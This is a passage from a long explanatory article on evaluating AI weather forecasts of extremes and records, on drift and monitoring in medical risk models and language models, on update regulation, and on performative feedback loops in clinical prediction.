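twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [ F(x) − H(x) ]² dx.

This is a proper score because the threshold is set before the outcome is known. With a threshold of 35 °C in the same example, a forecaster who honestly gives a 10% chance of 40 °C scores 0.9² × 5 = 4.05 K on hot days and 0.1² × 5 = 0.05 K on the others, for an average of 0.45 K. That is better (lower) than the average of 4.5 K for always predicting 40 °C or 0.5 K for always predicting 30 °C.

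Zhang and colleagues were aware of the dilemma, so they also compared the operational GraphCast and the IFS on cases in which both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. The IFS was still more accurate. This check leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict and every false alarm that only one model raised.

### The same records, scored differently

Zhang later joined a team that applied several scores to the same forecasts. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, used the same definition of a record for 2022 and compared the IFS with GraphCast, Aurora and Pangu at lead times of one to ten days. Their miss and false-alarm rates give these results for every 100 records that occurred:

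| Model | Heat records caught | False alarms | Cold records caught | False alarms | Wind records caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Pangu | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

The IFS caught far more records but also raised far more false alarms. For every 100 heat records, it caught 26 more than Aurora and raised 88 more false alarms. A user who acts only when the forecast exceeds the record should prefer the IFS if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. The same user could also act on Aurora forecasts slightly below the record, which would catch more records and raise more false alarms.

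The ranking changed with the score. The IFS generally did best when Biegert and colleagues measured the squared error only on days with a record. When they used a squared error weighted towards values beyond the record, it did worse than all the learned models at longer lead times. The weighted score isn't neutral either, because it penalises a false alarm more than a missed record when the errors are the same size. If the record is 40 °C, the penalty is 1 K² for forecasting 39 °C when the temperature reaches 41 °C, but 3 K² for forecasting 41 °C when it reaches 39 °C.

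To reduce the influence of these choices, they also recalibrated each model's forecasts against the outcomes before scoring them. After recalibration, the IFS no longer led consistently. Most of the difference between the models had come from how often they forecast extremes rather than how well they distinguished extreme days from ordinary ones, although Pangu remained weakest. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings after recalibration, including at record thresholds. But recalibration uses outcomes that a forecaster would not yet have, so it measures how informative the forecasts could be after correction.

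### Learned ensembles and record heat

GraphCast, Pangu and AIFS Single tend to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, which understates extremes. Learned ensembles can avoid this. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

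For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble's Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, by 24%, and GenCast improved on it by 21%. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the IFS ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

A standard statistical correction easily repaired much of that fault, reducing the IFS figure to 9–16%. But the corrected ensemble overestimated the probability of record heat, and its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

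Wessel and colleagues argue that Zhang's comparison favoured the IFS because a single physics-based run does not shrink towards the average as GraphCast's forecasts do. Random scatter cannot be the whole explanation. If the single run differed from the ensemble average only by chance, it would be warmer in about half the record cases, but they found it was warmer in more than 80%. Its finer grid or a general tendency to forecast higher temperatures may also have helped.

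The choice of reference dataset matters even more when scoring forecasts of records than forecasts of ordinary weather. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast clearly beat the IFS ensemble against the operational analysis, but results against ERA5 were mixed. Readings from 5,778 stations supported the learned models. For record heat, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was better than the IFS ensemble's by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. This is good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast record heat, but it is limited to one year and doesn't cover wind or cold.

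### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Researchers can remove strong storms from a network's training data to test directly whether it can forecast storms stronger than any it was trained on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. The stronger a cyclone is, the lower the pressure at its centre. The team removed every training example in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm on the five-step hurricane scale.

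This removed a quarter of the examples, so they trained a control on an equally small set that kept all the strong storms. They also trained one version on the full data, one without strong storms in the western Pacific, and one without strong storms in the North Atlantic. They trained each version five times from different random starting values, for 25 networks in all.

The test cases were 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The full version and the control forecast the storms' intensification fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. The version trained without strong storms hardly ever forecast a pressure below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970 hPa. When it started from a storm that was already very strong, it forecast that the storm would weaken, which would have falsely reassured people in the storm's path. Yet its global scores were about the same as those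 of the other versions. Its storm tracks were also about the same, because large-scale winds steer cyclones and those winds are not rare.

The networks trained without strong storms in one ocean did much better. For 3 of 13 Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific storms matched the full version, so it had learned something useful from the Atlantic. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for rain in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, which studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. The storm brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 by 100 km square, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS forecast a peak above 50 mm, but FuXi stayed below 33 mm. The training data contained similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and the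 team found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

A local weather record is therefore less of a problem for a learned model if something similar has happened elsewhere. The greater risk is a storm stronger than any of its kind in the training data. The withheld-cyclone experiment tested one older model on one hazard, and models may extrapolate more easily to other kinds of weather.

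### A model trained on more cyclones

A newer model, WeatherNext Cyclones, has narrowed the gap in cyclone strength. Alet, Andersson and colleagues (*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, 2026) trained it on both ECMWF analyses and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. The database supplies the peak winds that analyses on a coarse grid miss. They tested the model on 2023–2025, retraining it for each test year on data through the end of the previous year.

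Three days ahead, its error in peak wind was 3.75 knots (1.9 metres per second) smaller than that of HAFS, NOAA's specialised hurricane model. It also predicted rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, more accurately. Hits as a share of all hits, misses and false alarms were 0.5, compared with just under 0.3 for the leading models. At longer lead times, an average of several conventional models still predicted strength better, and combining the two gave the best results.

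This improvement comes largely from giving the network better data on strong storms. Nobody has tested WeatherNext Cyclones with the strongest storms withheld from training, so we don't know whether it can extrapolate to them. Models without such data still underestimate peak winds. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 located about 90% of 41 storms better than the IFS ensemble did, according to Chalumeau and colleagues, but the peak winds it predicted were still too weak.

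### The European heatwaves of 2026

The summer of 2026 was the warmest on record in western Europe and tested ECMWF's forecasts in real time. *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) compared forecasts for London Heathrow on 26 May and Angers, in western France, on 24 June. In both cases, the AIFS forecasts made in the last few days beforehand were warmer than those of the IFS and closer to the observed temperature. The AIFS ensemble also gave a stronger signal of heat five to eight days ahead.

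The IFS, a physics-based model, has underestimated peak temperatures in heatwaves for years, a fault that critics expect learned models to have. ECMWF has not found a clear cause.

Both examples are days of extreme heat, so a model that was always too warm would have done well on them. Magnusson's average errors for two-day forecasts are more informative because they include every day from May to July. At midday, the IFS had a larger cold bias than AIFS over France, which is evidence that AIFS was really better there. Over Germany, AIFS had the stronger warm bias, so its hot forecasts there deserve more caution.

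The review also found practical gaps. AIFS produces output only every six hours, so it can miss the day's highest temperature, and Magnusson had to compare temperatures at 12 UTC instead. ECMWF also needs AIFS forecasts for many past dates before it can judge how unusual a new forecast is compared with what the model usually predicts.

ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) examines longer-range forecasts of the four heatwaves in France. Forecasts for the second week ahead predicted the timing of the first three but missed the one in August. Forecasts for more than two weeks ahead indicated a warm summer but gave little information about when the heatwaves would come. These results are for the physics-based system, because ECMWF is still developing a version of AIFS for this range.

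A full review would also count the heatwaves that each system predicted but never came. Magnusson (2026) notes in a set of ECMWF slides that this requires deciding what counts as an event and, for an ensemble, what probability counts as a warning. ECMWF could make both decisions before next summer.

### Checks that do not wait for a disaster

Some faults are visible in a forecast before anyone knows the outcome. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) proposes nine tests of physical consistency. The simplest tests whether the global mass of dry air stays constant throughout a ten-day forecast, as it should. Others compare trends in water and energy with those in an analysis, measure how much fine detail the forecast keeps, or check whether winds fit the pressure pattern.

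In a tropical cyclone, the wind V at distance r from the centre should roughly satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 100 km from the centre, with f = 0.00005 per second, a wind of 40 metres per second requires that surface to rise by about 1.8 metres per kilometre outwards. A forecast with the same wind but a slope of 1.1 metres per kilometre would be inconsistent, because that slope supports only about 30 metres per second.

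A failed test shows that something in the forecast is unphysical, but the forecast may still be useful. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet broke this balance within about 200 km of the storm centre whether or not it had trained on strong storms. Both versions therefore failed the test, although one forecast Category 5 storms and the other missed them. A forecast can also pass the tests and be inaccurate. For example, the real weather map from the same date ten years ago would pass almost every test but would be useless as a forecast for tomorrow.

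Stress tests put a model in conditions that have not yet occurred. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the starting conditions of a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, but its pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They did the same with four other hurricanes.

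Before each release, a team could run its learned model and a physics-based one from such a starting point. If only the learned model failed to deepen the storm, the team would know where to investigate. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both models could be wrong and there is no real outcome to check them against.

Withholding known extremes from training provides a real outcome to compare forecasts with, but it tests the training method rather than the released model. Retraining is also slow. Each FourCastNet network took about seven days to train on four graphics processors, so training all 25 one after another would take almost half a year.

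## Which lessons carry over to medicine and language models?

Hospitals and users of language models also depend on systems trained on old data. A hospital usually finds out what happened to a patient, though it may take weeks. A language model answers questions of every kind, and nobody scores most of its answers.

### Good ranking, wrong risks

Medical researchers judge a risk model partly by discrimination, which is how well it ranks patients by risk. They usually measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a random patient who had the outcome received a higher predicted risk than a random patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers also check calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. About 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the outcome.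 Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, just as adding the same bias to every weather forecast leaves the standard deviation of the errors unchanged.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital in Perth, Australia, will admit (*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*). They trained it on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017. They then froze one copy, retrained others every three or six months, and scored them all on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

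| Measure | Frozen model, 2016–17 | Frozen model, 2018–23 | Retrained every six months, 2018–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| Daily error in beds needed | 0.04 | 7.42 | 4.02 |

The expected calibration error sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, then averages the gap between the predicted and actual rates:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |p_b − y_b|,

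where group b has n_b of the N patients, an average predicted risk of p_b and an actual rate of y_b. This error almost quadrupled, although the frozen model ranked patients slightly better than before. The hospital saw about 208 patients a day in the test years, so an average error of 3.6 percentage points in the predicted risk is enough to miscount the beds by 7.4. A manager who watched only the AUROC would have seen nothing wrong.

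The bed error appears to be a signed average. With about 180 patients a day in 2016–17, chance alone would put a typical day's forecast off by four or five beds, so the average could be 0.04 only if overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. As with temperature forecasts, the signed error showed a decline that another score did not.

To find out what had changed, Williams and colleagues compared the inputs with those of the training years, using the population stability index,

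PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i).

Here p_i is the old share of category i and q_i is the new one. If two equally common complaints shift to 70% and 30%, the index is 0.17, which counts as a moderate change. The index for the complaints that brought patients in exceeded 0.25, the threshold for a large change, in all but one quarter. The model's worst quarter was early 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave, so part of the decline was abrupt.

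Retraining every three months was no better than retraining every six. The retrained models' errors in predicting beds also grew over time, perhaps because each retraining used all earlier data. By the start of 2023, the latest six months made up only about 7% of the training data.

Other studies have found the same pattern. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) reports on a model that predicts severe tooth loss from a US health survey. Between 2016 and 2024 its AUROC slipped from 0.864 to 0.850, but by the end there were only 79% as many cases as it predicted. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026), which uses a Silesian intensive-care registry, calls this level drift. The overall risk moves, while the relative weight of each predictor stays the same. Correcting it takes one number, a:

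ln[ p_new / (1 − p_new) ] = a + ln[ p_old / (1 − p_old) ].

For the tooth-loss model in 2024, a was −0.36, which lowers a predicted risk of 10% to 7.2%. If the weights themselves have changed (structural drift, in the registry study's terms), developers have to retrain the model. In that registry, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death differed between periods, but the changes partly cancelled out and the model as a whole showed only level drift.

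### Alarms for clinical models

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used an alarm to determine when to update models. They trained the models on operations at US veterans' hospitals in 2013 to predict death, pneumonia and unplanned readmission within 30 days, then ran them on almost 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. The alarm compares older and newer calibration errors within a window of recent cases. If the newer errors are larger by more than chance would explain, it signals a decline and identifies which recent cases to use for the update. They then used a second test to select the smallest update that works, from no change to reshaping the model's whole calibration curve.

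The mortality model needed two recalibrations in ten years, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. Recalibration stabilised the calibration of all three models but restored the accuracy of only the readmission model.

The overall alarm did not protect every group equally. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients, and recalibration helped both but did not close the gap. Women had only 9% of the operations, so a five-percentage-point error affecting only women would move the overall average by less than half a point. The choice of score also mattered, because in the original pneumonia model the calibration gap between men and women narrowed while the accuracy gap widened.

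An alarm based on 30-day outcomes is always at least a month late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests watching an earlier outcome as well, such as survival to day 5 for a model that predicts survival to day 30. The earlier outcome gives a faster warning but wouldn't reveal a fault that affects only later deaths.

Hospitals can also look for changes without waiting for outcomes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this for a model that predicts death within two weeks at seven Toronto hospitals. The method compares the model's predictions for recent and earlier patients, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. It can detect a change in the inputs, P(x), but it misses a change in the outcomes of patients with the same inputs, because the model's predictions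 for them stay the same.

The Toronto data also show that a register of upstream changes should include changes in which tests doctors order, as well as new equipment. When two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, the method found no shift. It did detect shifts at another hospital, where doctors began ordering fewer BNP blood tests for heart failure and fewer D-dimer blood tests for clots. After each of those shifts, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease was 0.12 lower.

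Subasri and colleagues also found that updating the model after an alarm worked better than leaving it fixed during the pandemic. They report an AUROC gain of 0.44. Because AUROC cannot exceed 1, the fixed model could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing, so the finding that updating helped is more believable than the size of the gain.

### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical record software, released a model that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. University of Michigan researchers tested it on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), gives the model's AUROC as 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.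 The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

The gap came from how each group defined sepsis and which scores it counted, not from drift. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset by when doctors responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after doctors had acted. Weather forecasters face a similar choice between checking forecasts against an analysis or against station readings, but that choice changes the score much less.

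Later studies confirmed the weak result but found large differences between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65 for a combined cohort of about 923,000. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

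In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital system can fine-tune on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Both versions scored the same patients, but doctors saw only version 2's alerts. Version 2 had a higher AUROC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. An easier mix of patients cannot explain the difference, but the alerts may have influenced whom doctors tested and treated.

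The test also showed why each hospital needs its own verification. The score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a single alert threshold would work badly. Even at these local thresholds, only 13 to 26% of the visits that set off an alert involved sepsis. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, who made up 10 to 30% of the cases, because the model is unreliable for them.

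Measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate whole visits or individual scores. The figures above are for whole visits, but the model produces a score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every score separately over the full stay, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) notes that most studies of such models do not validate them this thoroughly.

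Hospitals were slow to replace version 1. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1. ECMWF, by contrast, moved every user to AIFS v2 on the same day.

### Approving updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices seek approval for future updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The current rules for AI are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, final guidance from August 2025. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) explains that a plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and validating them, and their likely effects. Once FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. *FDA Issues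 Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application.

For example, a company might plan to recalibrate a risk model twice a year on data from the last twelve months of patients. It could promise to release the update only if the calibration error falls and the AUROC drops by no more than 0.01 in any listed patient group. Extending the model to a different disease would fall outside that plan.

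Other countries may adopt similar rules. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised principles for such plans in 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The rules for devices that use generative AI, including language models, are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

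The European Union's AI Act puts more weight on what happens after release. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's lifetime. For a system that keeps learning, Article 43 exempts changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them at the first one, much as an FDA plan does. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2028 at the latest.

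| Step | ECMWF | US change control plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who releases an update | ECMWF | The manufacturer, within limits that the FDA has approved | The provider, within limits set at the first assessment |
| When the acceptance test is fixed | No published criteria for AIFS | Before the first update | Before the first update, for changes planned in advance |
| Evidence before release | Scorecards and a parallel run | The validation method in the plan | The tests in the technical documentation |
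| Checks after release | Daily scores against new weather | The manufacturer's quality system | A monitoring plan for the system's lifetime |
| What outsiders can see | Scores, model weights and known issues | Product labelling | Article 72 does not require providers to publish results |

ECMWF could require an acceptance test written before the results are known, as medical manufacturers must do. Medical regulators could ask for public scorecards and lists of known faults like ECMWF's. Advance approval works best for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. A plan for routine retraining would not have prevented the false rain in AIFS, because nobody expected the model to misuse soil moisture.

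### Why a language model's answers get worse

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on text written before a cut-off date. Its answers can get worse because the world changes, people use it differently or the provider alters it, and each cause needs a different test.

Ageing knowledge is a change in P(y|x). The question "Who is the prime minister?" stays the same while the right answer changes. The news model that Madaan and colleagues left unchanged, whose perplexity was 30% higher than that of an updated one, is an example. The formula is

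perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) Σ ln p_i ],

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The 30% gap means that the old model gave the correct word about 23% less probability, on a geometric average. That does not mean 23% more wrong answers, since much of the loss may come from unfamiliar names. Their models had 70 to 770 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial models, which can also search the web. The 30% therefore says little about how fast those models age.

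A slow decline in a medical model's performance can be hard to detect. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* (2026) trained models on radiology reports from 2017 to identify neck fractures, then tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022 in 90-day windows. It scored them by F1, which penalizes both missed fractures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. With standard fine-tuning, a model with about four billion parameters averaged 0.871, with a standard deviation of 0.062 across windows. A decline of 0.02 would be hard to see amid that variation. The study reports a better training method that raised the average to 0.893, but a five-year average doesn't show whether the model did worse in the last year than in the first.

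A change in users alters P(x). Suppose a model answers 90% of coding questions and 60% of legal questions correctly. If the share of legal questions rises from 10% to 30%, its overall accuracy falls from 87% to 81%, even though the model has not changed. Reporting accuracy separately for each type of question, or weighting the types by a fixed mix, removes this effect.

A provider's update is an upstream change for everyone who builds on the model. They can detect such a change by asking the model the same questions repeatedly. Suppose a company asks 500 fixed questions every week, and after an update 25 answers that used to be right are wrong and 10 that used to be wrong are right. Accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about √35/500, or 1.2 points. With 500 new questions each week and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and the same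 drop could easily be due to chance. A language model's answers often vary at random, so the company should first repeat the questions without an update to learn how many answers change anyway.

### Tasks with quick outcomes

Code gives the fastest outcome, because a program passes or fails its tests within seconds. This allows daily scoring, although the tests can miss faults they were not designed to find. Public tests also leak into later training data. A fair evaluation therefore needs problems that first appeared after the model's cut-off date, and the model must not be able to look up the solutions.

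Forecasting questions are the closest match to weather. If a model gives a 70% chance that a law will pass by June, anyone can score that probability in July with the same squared error that meteorologists use for rain. The average of forecast minus outcome shows whether the model predicts too much change or too little. As with weather, judging the model requires comparing it with a reference on the same questions, such as human forecasters or a simple rule based on how often similar events happened before.

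Extracting facts from documents falls in between, because a person can check the answer, but checking takes work. A team could have experts check a random sample of a few hundred answers each month. Summaries, advice and long reports are harder to evaluate, since two experts may disagree about which version is better. User ratings arrive quickly, but they measure whether people liked an answer, and people can like an answer that is confident but wrong.

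### Do 91% of models degrade with time?

A widely read figure suggests that 91% of machine learning models degrade over time. The Towards Data Science blog post *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* presents this as a finding about machine learning in general. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four fairly simple kinds of model: a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a basic neural network. The 32 datasets covered flight delays at US airports (15), stock prices (11), waiting times at hospital clinics (4) and the weather in Basel (2).

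For each of the 128 combinations, they ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each time they picked a random date t, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model dT days later. They then calculated

E_rel = MSE(t + dT) / MSE(t).

A value of 1 means the model is as accurate as when it was new. Because the start dates vary, this design separates the effect of a model's age from the effect of the calendar date. The Perth study had a frozen model with only one start date, so it could not fully separate the effect of ageing from that of the pandemic.

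Vela and colleagues report degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations (116 or 117), but they do not say how much the error must rise to count as degradation. In one analysis they call a model accurate as long as E_rel stays below 2, but they do not say whether they used this limit for the 91%. That figure might therefore include both a model whose error rose by 5% and one whose error rose tenfold.

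The 91% figure also depends on the mix of datasets. Airports and stocks account for 104 of the 128 combinations. If all of those degraded, the overall rate would reach 91% with only 12 or 13 of the 24 hospital and weather combinations degrading, so the rate for hospitals and weather could be as low as half. The combinations also aren't independent, since the stocks belong to the same market and four models share each dataset.

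Training on a single year, rather than the 44 years of weather that AIFS learned from, also makes ageing more likely. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price above the highest one in that data. If the price climbs from 100 to 150 in the following years, the error grows greatly, but this is a known limit of the method.

For Basel, the linear regression stayed about equally accurate for several years, while a neural network trained on the same data began to degrade after about a year. This is good evidence that models can age differently on the same data. The 91% figure does not establish what share of deployed systems get worse, how fast, or whether large weather and language models behave the same way.

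### Which practices transfer

In the table, "transfers" means that a team could adopt the practice largely as weather centres use it.

| Practice | Medicine | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reference | Needs altering: run an old version or a simple risk score silently on the same patients, and expect changes in care to affect both | Needs altering: fixed questions reveal provider updates, but an old model's knowledge ages too |
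| Signed errors by subgroup | Transfers where outcomes come quickly, as with admissions; small groups often lack the data | Transfers for forecasting questions; most other tasks lack the data |
| Upstream-change register | Transfers, but must include changes in which tests doctors order | Lacks the data unless the provider announces its changes |
| Chronological holdout | Transfers | Needs altering: use only material from after the cut-off date and block web searches for the answers |
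| Parallel run | Needs altering: only one version can guide care, so the other has to run silently | Transfers if the provider keeps both versions available |
| Public issue list | Transfers | Needs altering: list the exact wording and model version, because a fault may depend on both |

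## Where does the comparison with weather fail?

A forecast of rain does not make rain more or less likely. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) contrasts weather in this respect with intensive care, where doctors act on a prediction to change what happens next. Weather models are easy to monitor largely because of this difference and several less obvious ones.

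### A hospital model that works too well

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 similar patients, each with a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Its model correctly predicts 40% for each. Doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 30% or more, and treatment halves the risk. They treat all 1,000 patients, and 200 have a heart attack instead of 400.

The monitoring system compares 400 predicted heart attacks with 200 actual ones and reports that the model overpredicts by 20 percentage points. The developers retrain the model on these records, and the new version predicts a 20% risk for similar patients. That is below the treatment threshold, so doctors stop treating these patients, and 400 of the next 1,000 have a heart attack. The retraining has caused 200 heart attacks that treatment would have prevented.

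If the developers retrain again, the predicted risk returns to 40% and treatment resumes. With regular retraining, the hospital would alternate between 200 and 400 heart attacks, an average of 300. If the developers had left the model alone, there would have been 200 every time. Running a frozen older model silently on the same patients would not have exposed the mistake, because it would also have overpredicted.

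Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, explain that a medical risk score already in use affects the outcomes, so a replacement fitted to those outcomes gives the wrong risks. Lenert and colleagues had warned in 2019 that medical risk models would become "victims of their own success" in this way. In a simulation by Vaid and colleagues using 130,000 critical care admissions, retraining a model that predicts death reduced its specificity, the share of survivors it classifies correctly, by 9 to 39%, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

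### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts, usually because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field that Perdomo and colleagues founded in 2020, points out that standard machine learning assumes predictions have no such effect.

Let θ stand for all the parameters of a model, z for a case (the inputs and the outcome) and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's error on that case. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model. The expected error in use, called the performative risk, is

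PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

A deployed AI model can affect the cases its predictions are scored on. The distribution of weather may change over the years, but it does not depend on which model ECMWF runs.

Retraining uses the cases that arose under the current model, θ_k, to choose the next one:

θ_{k+1} = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from D(θ_k).

A model is stable if retraining on the cases it produces gives the same model. It is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.

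The two can differ even in a simple case. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose that when the model predicts a risk of p, doctors treat a share p of such patients. The share who have the event is then

r(p) = 0.5 − 0.4p.

A model trained before anyone used it predicts 50%. Repeated retraining changes this to 30%, then 38%, then 35%, and the prediction settles near 36%. The model is then stable, because it predicts 36% and 36% of patients have the event. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 39%, although only 34% of patients have the event. Its higher prediction leads doctors to treat more patients, which makes events rarer and outcomes easier to predict.

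The gap is small here, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that a stable model can be far from optimal. Neither model is best for the patients. A model that predicted 100% for every patient could lead doctors to treat everyone, and only 10% would then have the event, so the forecast would be very inaccurate even though the patients did better.

Retraining also does not always lead to a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which it does, including a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. The hospital with the 30% threshold has no stable model, because predicting 40% leads to a rate of 20%, and predicting 20% leads to a rate of 40%.

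### Predictions that make themselves come true

Acting on a prediction can make the predicted outcome less likely or more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of each effect. A warning that a patient may return to hospital can lead to care that prevents the return, while a prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe how retraining could make the second problem worse. Suppose a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients no longer get ECMO, more of them die, and the retrained model puts their chance of survival at zero. Even if the technology improved enough to save them, the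 hospital would have no record of this because it would not be using ECMO on them.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied this problem in simulations. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die even with full treatment, and a model wrongly predicts death for 90 of the other 900. In the worst case, doctors believe the model and give those 90 only comfort care, and they all die. The records then show 190 deaths, and the 90 false alarms appear as correct predictions.

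Their main simulation trained models on intensive-care records from 1996 to 1998 and updated them every year until 2019, assuming that every wrong prediction of death came true. Models with many layers deteriorated fastest, because they could fit the false outcomes more closely. The most effective defence was to exclude from retraining every patient the model had predicted would die. Adam and colleagues treat the prevented heart attacks of the first example as a separate problem that needs other methods. They also point out that a silent trial, in which doctors don't see the predictions, cannot reveal this kind of error. A parallel run of a weather model does not have this limitation.

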